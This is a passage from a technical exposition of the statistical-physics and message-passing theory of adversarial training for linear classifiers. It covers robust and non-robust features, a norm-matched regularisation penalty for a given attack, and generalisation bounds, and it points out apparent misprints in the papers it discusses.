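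- Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, who treat a model with hidden variables, print 2ε√P for a Euclidean attack. The square root belongs in the denominator, the 2 should go, and the ratio of examples to observed features is missing.

All three papers report simulations that agree with their theoretical curves, so these are probably misprints and not errors in the calculations behind the curves.

### Which steps are heuristic

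The average over the data is exact for every whole number r. What follows is less secure.

The calculation derives a formula for whole-number r and then uses it near r = 0. This isn't valid in general, because different functions can agree at every whole number. For instance, adding a multiple of sin(πr) to a function changes its behaviour near zero but none of its values at whole numbers.

The calculation also takes the limits in the wrong order. The replica identity requires r to go to 0 at fixed d, but the saddle point appears only when d goes to infinity first. The number of pairs of replicas, r(r − 1)/2, is also negative for r between 0 and 1, which turns some maxima into minima. The recipe therefore requires only a stationary point of F.

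Replica symmetry is an assumption, and it fails in many non-convex problems, where different replicas can settle near different minima of H. There are good grounds for it here because H is convex and the ridge penalty gives it a curvature of at least λ in every direction, so it has only one minimum. By the Brascamp–Lieb inequality, the variance of each weight under the Gibbs distribution is at most 1/(Bλ), so the replicas must concentrate around that minimum. The equations are consistent with this bound, since V is B times the average variance of a weight and V = 1/(λ + V̂ + P̂) never exceeds 1/λ.

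### The rigorous route through message passing

Tanner and colleagues give the replica calculation as an alternative derivation. Their proof uses approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm that solves the training problem and whose progress is exactly predictable in high dimension.

Let X be the matrix whose rows are the inputs. For isotropic features, their algorithm amounts to repeating four steps, starting from some w and V and a vector s of zeros:

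1. Compute the corrected scores ω = Xw/√d − V·s, using s from the previous round.
2. Let each example pull on its score, by setting sᵢ = yᵢG(yᵢωᵢ) with the current P = ‖w‖²/d.
3. Compute V̂ = −(1/d) Σᵢ G′(yᵢωᵢ) and P̂ = (ε/√P)·(1/d) Σᵢ yᵢsᵢ.
4. Set V to 1/(λ + V̂ + P̂), and then replace w by V·(V̂w + Xᵀs/√d).

The correction −V·s in the first step distinguishes the algorithm from ordinary gradient methods. When the algorithm computes a score for example i, that example has already influenced w and so raised its own margin. The correction removes this influence, so the corrected scores behave like scores on fresh inputs.

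If the iteration converges, its fixed point is the minimiser. At a fixed point, the first step becomes Xw/√d = ω + V·s, so each fitted margin, once lowered by the attack's shift ε√P, is the proximal point in the definition of G. The last step reduces to the stationarity condition (λ + P̂)w = Xᵀs/√d, which is sufficient for a minimum when the problem is convex. This argument holds for any data set, Gaussian or not.

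The next part, state evolution, requires Gaussian data. Tanner and colleagues use a theorem that Javanmard and Montanari proved in 2013 for algorithms of this type. After any fixed number of rounds, as d goes to infinity, the entries of ω and w follow simple Gaussian laws whose parameters are given by a recursion in a few scalars. For this algorithm, the recursion uses the eight equations to update the scalars on the left from those on the right, so a fixed point of the recursion is a solution of the equations.

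State evolution covers only a fixed number of rounds, so proving that the minimiser obeys the equations also requires showing that the algorithm converges to it. Gerbelot, Abbara and Krzakala (2020), in *Asymptotic Errors for Teacher-Student Convex Generalized Linear Models*, made this the key step in their proof of a replica formula that Kabashima had conjectured for training without an attacker. They treated a related message-passing algorithm as a dynamical system and showed that its distance to the solution shrinks by a constant factor per round if the problem is sufficiently strongly convex.

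Tanner and colleagues show that their algorithm solves the training problem if it converges, but do not establish convergence in the same way. They also give a second argument, which fixes P and P̂ so that adversarial training becomes ordinary training with a shifted loss and a larger ridge penalty. A 2022 theorem of Loureiro and colleagues then supplies the six equations for m, q, V and their conjugates, and the conditions P = ‖w‖²/d and P̂ = (ε/√P)·(1/d) Σᵢ Gᵢ supply the last two. Because P and P̂ depend on the data, this argument also requires a proof that they converge. The version of Gordon's argument that treats the shift t = ε√P as an optimisation variable avoids this difficulty.

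### A case that can be solved by hand

With the linear loss g(t) = −t, every example pulls equally hard whatever its margin, so G = 1 and G′ = 0. Take a teacher with ρ = 1. The loss equations become

m̂ = α√(2/π), q̂ = α, V̂ = 0 and P̂ = αε/√q.

Write S for √(2α²/π + α), which is the square root of m̂² + q̂. The equation for q then reads √q·(λ + αε/√q) = S, so

√q = (S − αε)/λ.

The cosine of the angle between w and w* is

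c = m/√q = m̂/S = 1/√(1 + π/(2α)),

which contains neither ε nor λ. The training budget shortens w but does not turn it. Adversarial training therefore has no effect on either error until w disappears altogether. That happens when αε reaches S, or

ε = √(2/π + 1/α).

For α = 2, the cosine is 0.748 and the standard error arccos(c)/π is 0.231. A Euclidean test attack of size 0.5 adds a boundary error of 0.233, giving a robust error of 0.463. The vector w collapses to zero at a training budget of 1.066.

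A direct calculation confirms all this without replicas. For the linear loss, the stationarity condition makes w a positive multiple of Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, whatever the training budget. The component of this sum along the teacher is close to n√(2/π), because the absolute value of a standard Gaussian has mean √(2/π). The perpendicular part has squared length close to nd. Dividing the total squared length by d² gives 2α²/π + α, which is S². The minimum of H/d is −λq/2, which equals F at its stationary point.

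For the linear loss, the proximal operator adds V to each training example's margin. This shift comes from the example's own term in the sum Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. Its relative size is V/√q = 1/S, which is 0.469 at α = 2. The fitted classifier therefore misclassifies only 8.7% of its training examples but 23.1% of fresh ones.

The linear loss is not one anyone would choose in practice, but two of its features carry over to other losses. First, when λ is very large, all margins are close to zero, and any loss that is differentiable there with a negative slope acts like a linear one. Second, the collapse threshold is the same for every such convex loss, at every λ > 0. Above the threshold, w = 0 is optimal by the same tangent argument as in the mixture model. Below it, moving w a little along Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ lowers H, so w = 0 is not optimal. As α grows, the threshold falls towards √(2/π), about 0.80, so in this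 model training with a larger budget than that gives w = 0 even with unlimited data.

The linear loss gives every example equal weight. This is inefficient when labels are noiseless, because examples near the boundary carry the most information about its position. The standard error under this loss falls only as 1/√(2πα) for large α, whereas the best possible estimator's error falls at a rate of 1/α.

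### Translation into Gordon's scalars

The replica variables and the scalars from Gordon's theorem describe the same solution. The table translates between them for a Euclidean attack and a teacher with ρ = 1. For regression, g is half the squared residual and λ is zero. The factors of α arise because Tanner and colleagues sum the loss in their classification problem, while Taheri and colleagues average it in their scalar problem. Their penalty λ corresponds to λ/(2α) here.

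| Replica variable | Gordon's scalars in classification | Gordon's scalars in regression |
|---|---|---|
| V | τ_g/β | τ_g/β |
| √q̂ | √α·β | β |
| m̂ | α times the multiplier m̂ | τ_h/a |
| P̂ | αεγ/√q | γ/√q |
| λ + V̂ + P̂ | ατ_h/η | τ_h/a + γ/√q |
| ε√P | t | ε√q |

The noise in each weight relative to the signal is √q̂/m̂. In regression this ratio is aβ/τ_h, the noise level ν found earlier.

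Gordon's theorem gives a min-max problem that specifies which scalars to minimise and which to maximise, and this structure makes it possible to prove uniqueness. The replica method gives a stationary point of F without specifying whether to minimise or maximise over each scalar, but its equations already have the form of an update rule.

### Solving the equations for other losses

For most losses the equations have no closed-form solution, and the fixed point is found by iteration, starting from a guess for m, q, V and P. Each round computes the four conjugates from the loss equations and inserts them into the weight equations to get new values of m, q, V and P. The rounds repeat until the values stop changing. If the values oscillate, it helps to move only part of the way to the new ones in each round. Without these partial steps, the iteration is state evolution, so its intermediate values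 also predict the progress of the message-passing algorithm if both start from matching values.

Each round needs only one-dimensional integrals. The fresh margin in units of its standard deviation, ν = ω/√q, has density 2φ(ν)Φ(cν/√(1 − c²)), which is the integrand of the boundary error. The function G depends on the loss. For the hinge loss and an attack shift of t = ε√P,

- G = 1 if ω − t is below 1 − V;
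- G = (1 − ω + t)/V if ω − t lies between 1 − V and 1;
- G = 0 if ω − t is above 1.

In the middle range, the example ends up exactly at an attacked margin of 1, the kink of the loss. V̂ is α/V times the share of fresh inputs in that range. For the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−x)), G solves

G = 1/(1 + exp(ω − t + VG)),

which takes a few steps of Newton's method at each value of ω.

The linear loss shows how fast the iteration converges. Its equations reduce to the single update

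√q → S√q/(λ√q + αε).

With α = 2, λ = 1 and ε = 0.5, starting from √q = 1, the next values are 1.066, 1.100, 1.117 and 1.125, and the limit is 1.132. Close to the solution, each iteration multiplies the error by αε/S, which is the ratio of the training budget to the collapse threshold and equals 0.47 here. Convergence therefore slows as the budget approaches the threshold, and above the threshold the iteration drives √q to zero. P̂ then diverges because √P is in its denominator. The product P̂√P stays finite, so it is safer to store that product near the threshold.

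## Classification when features differ in usefulness and robustness

Under a Euclidean attack on features of equal variance, the classifier best aligned with w* is also the most robust. But in real data such as photographs, some directions vary a lot from image to image while many others hardly vary, and even a small perturbation can be larger than the variation in those. *A High Dimensional Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio et al., 2024), the preprint of the paper discussed above, builds such differences into the teacher model.

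### The Block Feature Model

The Block Feature Model splits the d features into blocks and gives each block four numbers.

| Symbol | Meaning within a block |
|---|---|
| ψ | variance of each feature |
| t | mean square of the true weights |
| Δ | entry of the training attack's matrix, called the defence matrix |
| Υ | entry of the test attack's matrix |

Each attack is weighted by a matrix. A large Δ for a block lets the training attacker perturb that block more, so training protects it more. Tanner and colleagues usually fix the trace of each matrix, so that the budget sets the overall strength of an attack and the matrix determines only how that strength is distributed.

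Two measures describe the features. Usefulness is the average of y(w*·x)/√d, the margin that the true vector itself achieves. Robustness is the same average after the worst test attack. With label noise τ, they equal

U = √(2/π)·ρ/√(ρ + τ²) and R = U − ε_test·√(w*ᵀΣ_Υw*/d),

where Σ_Υ is the matrix of the test attack. The idea comes from Ilyas and colleagues, who argued that image classifiers rely on features that predict the label well but that an attacker can easily alter. As Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, restates their definitions, every feature is first rescaled to unit variance. The formulas above omit this step, so U grows with the length of w*. Dividing U by √ρ restores the scale, and the result determines the lowest possible standard error, arccos(√(π/2)·U/√ρ)/π.

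For example, a single block with ε_test = 0.2, τ = 0.05 and Υ = 1 has U = 0.80 for both (ψ, t) = (0.5, 2) and (ψ, t) = (2, 0.5), but R is 0.51 for the first pair and 0.66 for the second. With unlimited data, both pairs have a standard error of 0.016, but the boundary error is 0.207 for the first and 0.097 for the second.

### How the equations change

The four loss equations from the replica calculation stay the same. On the side of the weights, the isotropic formulas become averages over the joint distribution of ψ, Δ, Υ and the true weight. A single trained weight now behaves like

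w = (m̂ψw* + √(q̂ψ)·h)/(λ + V̂ψ + P̂Δ),

with h a standard Gaussian, and the order parameters are

- m = E[ψw*w], q = E[ψw²], P = E[Δw²] and A = E[Υw²];
- V = E[ψ/(λ + V̂ψ + P̂Δ)].

The new quantity A measures w against the test attack, just as P measures it against the training attack. The main text of the preprint misprints the numerators for P and A, but the correct ones follow from the formula for w. For general matrices, Tanner and colleagues use the eigenvalues of Σₓ and only the diagonal entries of the attack matrices in the eigenbasis of Σₓ. This is enough if all the matrices share their eigenvectors, as they do in the block model.

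### Where the trade-off comes from

The attack reaches every input whose margin is below κ standard deviations of the score, where now

κ = ε_test·√(A/q).

As before, better alignment with w* lowers the standard error but raises the boundary error, because the attacker can flip many of the newly corrected inputs back. At fixed κ, the sum of the two errors always falls as alignment improves, so this is not the real conflict between accuracy and robustness, although Tanner and colleagues interpret it that way. The conflict comes from A/q, which depends on how w divides its weight between features that the attacker can easily overwhelm and those it cannot.

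Some perturbations that flip the prediction also move the input across the teacher's boundary. Tanner and colleagues define a class-preserving error that excludes these cases, and find that it lies between the standard and robust errors.

### One kind of feature

With a single block, A/q equals Υ/ψ for every w, and κ is beyond the reach of training. The denominator λ + V̂ψ + P̂Δ is also the same for every weight, so it changes the length of w but not its direction. The training budget can affect the direction only through the noise level ν = √q̂/m̂, because

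c = √(ρ/(ρ + τ²)) / √(1 + ν²/ρ).

Since m̂ and q̂ both grow in proportion to α, ν² shrinks like 1/α. Adversarial training therefore changes the standard and robust errors by at most a constant divided by α. This bound is the first of the two main propositions of Tanner and colleagues.

They state the proposition for all budgets, but it holds only if the training budget stays below the level at which w collapses to zero and the labels are noisy. Without label noise, the standard error is arctan(ν/√ρ)/π, which is proportional to ν itself, so the budget's effect on this error can fade as slowly as 1/√α. They also remark that the proposition covers the setting of Javanmard and colleagues. It covers the features in that setting, but not the regression errors, which depend on the length of w and keep their trade-off even with unlimited data.

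In simulations with the logistic loss, d = 1000 and 20 runs, the errors closely matched the theory for blocks of high and low usefulness and robustness. As α grew, the standard error flattened out at a level determined mainly by usefulness, and the boundary error at a level determined mainly by robustness. The curves for different training budgets moved closer together.

### Two kinds of feature

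With two blocks, the training budget matters even with unlimited data. As α grows, the noise term disappears and λ becomes negligible. Each trained weight is then the true weight times a constant common to all features, times

1/(1 + (P̂/V̂)·Δ/ψ).

Training shrinks each block by a factor that depends on its ratio Δ/ψ. Let r be the factor for the non-robust block, which has the smaller variance, divided by the factor for the robust block. Ordinary training gives r = 1, and w points along w*. Lowering r turns w away from w*, which reduces c. It also takes weight off the features that are easy to attack, which reduces κ.

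The table shows the effect for two blocks of equal size with variances 5 and 0.2, t = Υ = 1, τ = 0.05 and ε_test = 0.2. Each entry is rounded separately.

| r | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 8.9% | 9.9% |
| 0.8 | 1.6% | 7.4% | 9.0% |
| 0.6 | 2.7% | 5.9% | 8.6% |
| 0.4 | 3.9% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| 0.2 | 5.1% | 4.4% | 9.5% |

The second main proposition assumes unlimited data, Υ = 1 and a defence Δ that shrinks the non-robust block at least as much as the robust one. Shifting Δ slightly towards the non-robust block then lowers r, provided that P̂/V̂ does not change enough to offset this. As a result, the boundary error falls and the standard error rises.

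Whether the robust error falls depends on the test budget. Suppose the shift reduces c by a small amount c′ and κ by κ′. Differentiating the robust error shows that there is a net gain exactly when

2Φ(cκ/√(1 − c²))·φ(κ)·κ′ > c′·exp(−κ²/(2(1 − c²))) / (π√(1 − c²)).

The left side measures how many correctly classified inputs leave the attacker's reach, and the right side measures how many inputs w no longer classifies robustly because its alignment is worse. As ε_test goes to zero, κ′ also goes to zero but the right side does not, so the shift does harm. For a large enough test budget, the exponential makes the right side negligible, and the shift helps. In the example, lowering r below 0.6 helps only for test budgets above about 0.19, and lowering it below 0.4 helps only for budgets above about 0.29.

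The printed proposition reverses this result. According to the proposition, a shift towards the robust block lowers boundary error and raises standard error, with a net gain for every sufficiently small test budget. The derivatives in the preprint's appendix have the opposite signs. The printed inequality is the one above with its direction reversed and the factors c′ and κ′ missing, so, up to those factors, it is the condition under which moving the defence towards the robust block helps.

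### Uniform and targeted defences

Tanner and colleagues compared three defences for variances 5 and 0.2, with Δ twice as large on the robust block, equal on both blocks, or twice as large on the non-robust block. With the same training budget and plenty of data, protecting the non-robust block more raised the standard error and lowered the boundary error, but did not always lower the robust error. Simulations at d = 1000 again agreed with the theory.

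The shrinkage formula explains the mixed result. The next table applies the three defences to the example above at two fixed values of P̂/V̂, which represents the strength of training.

| Defence | r at P̂/V̂ = 0.1 | Robust error | r at P̂/V̂ = 0.2 | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours robust block | 0.77 | 8.9% | 0.63 | 8.6% |
| Uniform | 0.68 | 8.7% | 0.52 | 8.6% |
| Favours non-robust block | 0.61 | 8.6% | 0.44 | 8.7% |

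Under weak training, the targeted defence of the non-robust block is best because r is still too high. Under stronger training, this defence lowers r too far. The uniform defence is close to the best in both cases. With equal Δ, the ratio Δ/ψ is 25 times larger in the non-robust block, so the uniform defence mostly protects the features that need it. Tanner and colleagues recommend the uniform defence for this reason.

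The behaviour was similar when the k-th feature had variance k^(−1.5), a rough model of natural images. With abundant data, uniform adversarial training lowered the boundary error but raised the standard error, and it did not always lower their sum. When the variances decay faster, more of the features are non-robust.

### Attacks that cost nothing to resist

The trade-off also depends on the direction of the attack relative to w*. If the attacker can move inputs only along one direction v, √A is proportional to |w·v|, and a defence has to make this overlap small.

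If v is orthogonal to w* and the features have equal variance, any weight that w has along v is estimation error. Training against attacks along v removes this weight, which lowers κ without losing accuracy. If v points along w*, w is accurate because of its overlap w·v. Shrinking w doesn't lower κ, because κ depends on the ratio A/q, and turning w away from w* raises the standard error. In general, v has a component along w* and one orthogonal to it, and adversarial training can neutralise only the orthogonal component without losing accuracy.

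Tanner and colleagues tested this at α = 100 with blocks containing 1% and 99% of the features, using the same matrix for the training and test attacks. When the attack concentrated on features orthogonal to the teacher on average, a large enough training budget reduced the boundary error to zero, so the robust error equalled the standard error. When it concentrated on the teacher's direction, the robust error was lowest at a single intermediate training budget, which in practice one would have to find by cross-validation. The geometric argument is heuristic in one respect, because their theorem assumes attack matrices that are invertible and independent of w*, and an attack along a single direction chosen relative to w* meets neither condition.

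### Tests on images

To look for robust and non-robust features in real data, Tanner and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the principal components of two image datasets. On CIFAR-10, they kept 2,500 components and distinguished between two of the ten classes. On FashionMNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, they kept 500 components and distinguished odd-numbered from even-numbered classes. They computed an empirical version of R for each component, labeled components above a cut-off robust and the rest non-robust, and then restricted the attack to one group or the other.

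| Data | Standard error | Attack on all components | Attack on robust components | Attack on non-robust components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 22.3% | 26.5% | 22.3% | 26.5% |
| FashionMNIST | 4.0% | 6.4% | 4.3% | 6.0% |

Nearly all the damage comes from the non-robust components. This is partly by construction, since the cut-off was chosen by hand so that these components would explain most of the boundary error. But such a cut-off was not guaranteed to exist.

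They then trained with three defence matrices: uniform, proportional to each component's variance, and inversely proportional to it. They judged the uniform and inverse defences effective, and on CIFAR-10 these two also gave the lowest standard errors, 19.5% and 19.7%, compared with 22.1% for the proportional defence. The undefended classifier had a higher standard error than all three, 22.3%, whereas the theory for unlimited data predicts that protecting non-robust features raises the standard error. Overfitting is a likely reason. Two classes of CIFAR-10 contain 10,000 training images, so α is at most 4, and the undefended classifier misclassified only 7.5% of its training images. When the classifier overfits, shrinking low-variance components removes noise as well as signal. On FashionMNIST, the choice of defence hardly affected the standard error, which stayed between 3.9% and 4.0%.

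### Is adversarial training only regularisation?

For a small budget, one can expand the worst-case loss in the shift ε√P. Each example with margin x contributes

g(x − ε√P) ≈ g(x) − g′(x)·ε√P + ½g″(x)·ε²P.

Since √P is proportional to √(wᵀΣw), where Σ is the defence matrix, the attack adds a multiple of a norm and a multiple of its square to the ordinary loss. Tanner and colleagues derive the same form for the logistic loss with a rougher approximation. They expand the loss around a margin of zero, where −g′ is 1/2 and ½g″ is 1/8, but only for examples whose attacked margin is negative, and they ignore the attack's effect on the rest. Because −g′ is still 0.27 at a margin of 1, the ignored examples also contribute, so the form of the penalty is more reliable than its coefficients. In their simulations, training with the approximate penalty gave learning curves that qualitatively matched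 those of adversarial training, though the computation was less stable.

The norm matters most when ε is small. Unlike a squared norm, it has a gradient that does not vanish as w shrinks, so a finite budget can reduce w to zero. It does not favour sparse vectors the way a sum of absolute weights would.

If the two coefficients were fixed numbers, adversarial training with a uniform defence would be equivalent to ridge regularisation. Any increasing penalty on the Euclidean length of w gives a vector that minimises the loss among all vectors up to some length, and a suitable ridge penalty gives the same vector. Tuning λ would then remove the effect of the training budget, as long as the attack did not already shrink w too much. But in the earlier experiment with a tuned ridge penalty, the standard error still depended on ε.

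The coefficients depend on w, because the slopes g′ depend on the margins, which depend on w. This is the effect of the attack's shift, which tuning λ cannot undo. The experiment is less decisive than this argument because label noise was low (τ = 0.05). The best λ may therefore have been close to zero, and some of the remaining dependence on ε could be excess shrinkage that λ cannot undo.

With a non-uniform defence, the penalty also depends on the direction of the weight vector, so a plain ridge penalty cannot match it even to first order in ε. Vilucchio and colleagues study which explicit regulariser suits a given attack.

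## Choosing the regularisation norm for a given attack

When the attack norm is known, the natural penalty is the dual norm of w, because the attack lowers every margin in proportion to that norm. Vilucchio and colleagues test this choice in the proportional limit for ℓp attacks, using standard Gaussian features and a penalty that amounts to (λ/r)Σⱼ|wⱼ|^r, with r free. Setting r = 1 penalises the sum of the absolute weights, and r = 2 gives the ridge penalty. The penalty matches the attack's dual norm when r equals the dual exponent p*.

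### A new penalty changes one proximal operator

The loss equations from the replica calculation carry over. The attack's shift is now εP^(1/p*), and the equation for P̂ becomes

P̂ = αε·P^(1/p* − 1)·E[G].

The penalty enters only on the side of the weights. Let b = m̂w* + √q̂·h be the combined pull of signal and noise on a single weight. The trained weight behaves like the x that minimises

½V̂x² − bx + (λ/r)|x|^r + (P̂/p*)|x|^p*.

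This minimiser is the proximal operator of the last two terms, divided by V̂, at the point b/V̂. It determines the other four scalars: m = E[w*w], q = E[w²], P = E[|w|^p*] and V = E[∂w/∂b]. A different penalty therefore requires a new solution of this one-dimensional problem and nothing else. (The journal version corrects the preprint's equation for q but not the one for P̂, whose error disappears under maximum-coordinate attacks because p* is then 1.)

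Under a maximum-coordinate attack, the solution is

- w = soft(b; λ + P̂)/V̂ for the ℓ1 penalty;
- w = soft(b; P̂)/(V̂ + λ) for the ℓ2 penalty.

With V̂ = 1 and λ = P̂ = 0.5, both penalties turn a pull of 2 into a weight of 1. A pull of 0.8 gives a weight of 0 under the ℓ1 penalty and 0.2 under the ℓ2 penalty. The ℓ1 penalty raises the threshold set by the attack, so increasing λ sets more weights to zero. The ℓ2 penalty divides all weights by the same number and doesn't change the threshold.

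That threshold is low when data are scarce. Since P̂ = αεE[G] and q̂ = αE[G²], it is at most ε√α standard deviations of the noise in b for any λ. At α = 0.01 and ε = 0.2, the bound is 0.02 standard deviations, and adversarial training with a ridge penalty sets fewer than 2% of the weights to zero. With so few examples, almost all the sparsity has to come from the penalty.

### ℓ1 against ℓ2 under maximum-coordinate attacks

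Vilucchio and colleagues solved the equations for the logistic loss and noiseless labels, with the same budget in training and testing. They tuned λ separately for each penalty to compare the types of penalty rather than their strengths. Simulations at d = 1000, with ten random data sets per point, agreed with the curves.

At ε = 0.2 and small α, the ℓ1 penalty gave a lower robust error than the ℓ2 and ℓ3 penalties. Across values of α and ε, ℓ1 beat ℓ2 when the budget was large and data were scarce, while ℓ2 did better with small budgets and more data. ℓ1 had the advantage because it was the only penalty for which the boundary error went to zero as α did.

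To explain this, Vilucchio and colleagues assume that m, q and P behave like powers of α when α is small. Expanding the error formulas gives, to leading order,

standard error ≈ ½ − m/(π√(ρq)) and boundary error ≈ εP^(1/p*)/√(2πq).

The boundary error vanishes if P^(1/p*) falls faster than √q. The expansion is analytic, but the powers of α come from straight-line fits to numerical solutions on a logarithmic scale, at ε = 0.3 and λ = 0.001. For the ℓ1 penalty, the fits give P/√q proportional to α^0.51. For ℓ2 and ℓ3, the powers cancel and the boundary error tends to a positive constant.

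The equations also yield the ℓ1 result without a fit. Under the ℓ1 penalty, a non-zero weight changes at rate 1/V̂ as b changes, so VV̂ equals the share of non-zero weights. On the loss side, V̂ is at most α/V because the proximal point never decreases as ω increases. The share of non-zero weights is therefore at most α, so there are no more non-zero weights than training examples. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, P/√q is at most √α, and the boundary error is at most √(2/π)·ε√α. At α = 0.01 and ε = 0.2, this limit is 0.016.

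With the ridge penalty, almost no weights are zero at small α and the rest are nearly Gaussian, so P/√q tends to √(2/π). At ε = 0.2, the boundary error tends to 0.063 and the robust error to 0.563, which is worse than the ½ obtained under any attack by always predicting the same label. The ℓ1 penalty avoids this extra error but does not make the classifier accurate. In the fits, the ℓ1 classifier's alignment with the teacher falls as α^0.91, compared with α^0.50 for ridge, so its standard error approaches ½ sooner as α decreases. It is more useful to compare the penalties at moderate α, where both classifiers have learned something.

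### The best exponent moves with the budget

The best penalty can be an ℓr norm with r between 1 and 2. At α = 1, Vilucchio and colleagues computed the robust error for 50 values of r at each of ten attack budgets ε, again with tuned λ. The best r fell smoothly from 2 to 1 as ε grew. At α = 0.1 the pattern was similar, whether they tuned λ or fixed it at 10⁻⁴.

The single-weight problem shows why the change is gradual. For small α and a fixed r above 1, the terms with V̂ and P̂ become negligible for nearly all weights, so each weight's size is proportional to |b|^(1/(r − 1)). An r near 1 exaggerates the differences between weights, while a large r evens them out. Since b is almost pure Gaussian noise at small α, the effect on κ (the attack's reach in standard deviations of the score) and on alignment can be calculated from Gaussian moments. The last column below uses these small-α values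 at α = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, so it is only approximate.

| r | κ/ε | Alignment relative to r = 2 | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| 1.25 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

Alignment is highest at r = 2 and changes little nearby, whereas κ falls steadily as r decreases. The best r is therefore slightly below 2 when the attack budget ε is small. As ε grows, reducing κ justifies a larger loss of alignment, so the best r moves towards 1.

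Vilucchio and colleagues examined two other attacks at α = 0.1. Under an ℓ3/2 attack, whose dual exponent is 3, the best r approached 3 as the budget grew. A few large weights make the model more vulnerable to this attack, so the penalty should favour more even weights. Under a Euclidean attack, the best r was close to 2. Here κ equals ε for every w, so only alignment matters.

The ℓ1 penalty again gave the lowest robust error in a test on real images, where linear classifiers were trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in the MNIST data set, with 784 pixels per image. The rescaled budgets of 1 and 2 allow each pixel to change by about 4% and 7% of the full brightness range. But λ was fixed at 0.001 for every penalty, so this test separates the choice of norm from the strength of the penalty less cleanly than the theoretical curves do.

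### Matrix-weighted attacks

For the constraint √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) ≤ ε, the dual norm is √(wᵀΣw), and the matching penalty is (λ/2)wᵀΣw. This penalty is heavier on features that the attacker can move further. If the penalty has entry s for a feature of variance ψ, only the denominator changes in the block model's formula for a trained weight, and it becomes λs + V̂ψ + P̂Δ. With s = Δ, the penalty and attack terms combine into (λ + P̂)Δ, much as the two combine for ℓ1.

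Vilucchio and colleagues define the attack norm with a matrix Σ_δ, but their asymptotic formulas fit a norm defined with Σ_δ⁻¹. Their worst-case bounds use the correct dual norm, √(wᵀΣ_δ⁻¹w), and lead them to recommend Σ_δ⁻¹ as the penalty matrix.

The experiment shows which version is meant. It uses two equal blocks of features with the same variance, and Σ_δ has entries of 1 for the first block and 2.5 for the second. The attacker can therefore move the first block further, so the matching penalty weights the blocks in the ratio 2.5 to 1. In theory and in simulations at d = 1000 with ten seeds, this penalty gave a lower robust error than ridge or the opposite weighting, and the gaps widened as ε grew from 0.1 to 0.3.

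The small-α calculation gives the same ranking. Compared with ridge, the matching penalty lowers κ by 17% and the opposite one raises it by 14%, while both reduce alignment by 8%. If P really contained Σ_δ instead of its inverse, the two penalties would swap places.

### A bound for any distribution

The original argument for the dual norm came from worst-case bounds, which don't require Gaussian data or a teacher. These bounds use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of predictors can fit pure noise. If each training input xᵢ is given a random sign σᵢ, the Rademacher complexity is the maximum of (1/n)Σᵢσᵢw·xᵢ over all w in the class, averaged over the random signs.

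Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, use it to bound the robust error. For any margin θ > 0 chosen in advance, with probability at least 95%, every w in the class satisfies

robust error ≤ training margin loss + (2/θ)·complexity + 4.1/√n.

The margin loss of an example is 1 if its attacked margin is negative, and falls linearly to 0 as that margin rises to θ. (Vilucchio and colleagues put the predicted sign where the score belongs, which makes this loss always 1.) The complexity now refers to attacked scores, and it is at most

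complexity without an attack + ε·(largest ‖w‖⋆ in the class)/(2√n).

The second term arises because the attack subtracts ε‖w‖⋆ from every margin, and the average of n random signs is typically of size 1/√n.

A penalty on the wrong norm can make this term large. Among vectors with ℓr norm at most W, the largest ℓp* norm is W·max(d^(1/p* − 1/r), 1). Under a maximum-coordinate attack, an ℓ2 constraint therefore introduces a factor of √d, while an ℓ1 constraint introduces no extra factor. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) proved this for maximum-coordinate attacks, and Awasthi and colleagues extended it to all ℓp attacks. Both papers also prove lower bounds on the complexity with the same factor, so a better proof could not remove it.

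Any r from 1 to p* avoids the factor, so this criterion alone does not single out the dual norm. For matrix-weighted attacks, Vilucchio and colleagues add an argument based on the smallest class {w : wᵀSw ≤ constant} that contains w*. The largest dual norm in this class is at least that of w*, and the two are equal for every w* only if S is proportional to Σ.

The bound is loose because it is so general. For standard Gaussian inputs and a ridge constraint, the complexity without an attack is √(q/α), where q is the largest squared length allowed. The right-hand side of the bound then exceeds 1 for every α up to 1, so the bound gives no information about the error when data are scarce. The term with ε is also a poor guide to the size of the effect. It equals the largest shift in the margin divided by 2√n, and with a properly scaled budget it vanishes in the proportional limit. In the exact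 equations, however, the penalty has a large effect through κ. This effect can be calculated because the equations assume Gaussian inputs and a known model for the labels.

### When the dual norm is not best

The size W of the class also depends on the norm. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank et al., 2024) evaluates the bound for maximum-coordinate attacks when some classifier separates the data robustly. The table shows how the bound's main terms grow for inputs with entries of order one, omitting a common factor of 1/√n. The unscaled budget is ε, and a sparse vector has k non-zero entries.

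| Teacher | Inputs | ℓ1 constraint | ℓ2 constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | d√(log d) + εd | d + εd |
| Sparse | Dense | k√(log d) + εk | √(kd) + ε√(kd) |
| Dense | Sparse | d√(log d) + εd | √(kd) + εd |
| Sparse | Sparse | k√(log d) + εk | k + ε√(kd) |

The dual norm has a clear advantage when the teacher is sparse. When the teacher is dense and the inputs are sparse, the bound favours ℓ2 even under attack, and ℓ1 did not do better in simulations by Tsilivis and colleagues. When both are dense, as in the Gaussian model, the bound predicts little difference between the two norms. In the simulations, they performed similarly without an attack, but ℓ1 did better by more than 20 percentage points under attack when data were scarce. The exact asymptotic results also favour ℓ1 in this case and are a better guide than the bound.

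Those simulations used no explicit penalty. On robustly separable data, the training algorithm selects a norm implicitly. Gradient descent converges to the direction of the robust max-margin classifier, which minimises the ℓ2 norm. Coordinate descent, which updates only the weight with the largest gradient, minimises the ℓ1 norm under the same constraints. Gradient descent can also favour a small ℓ1 norm if each weight is written as u² − v² and the algorithm adjusts u and v. However, the theory guarantees only a stationary point of the problem in u and v, which may not give the smallest ℓ1 norm.

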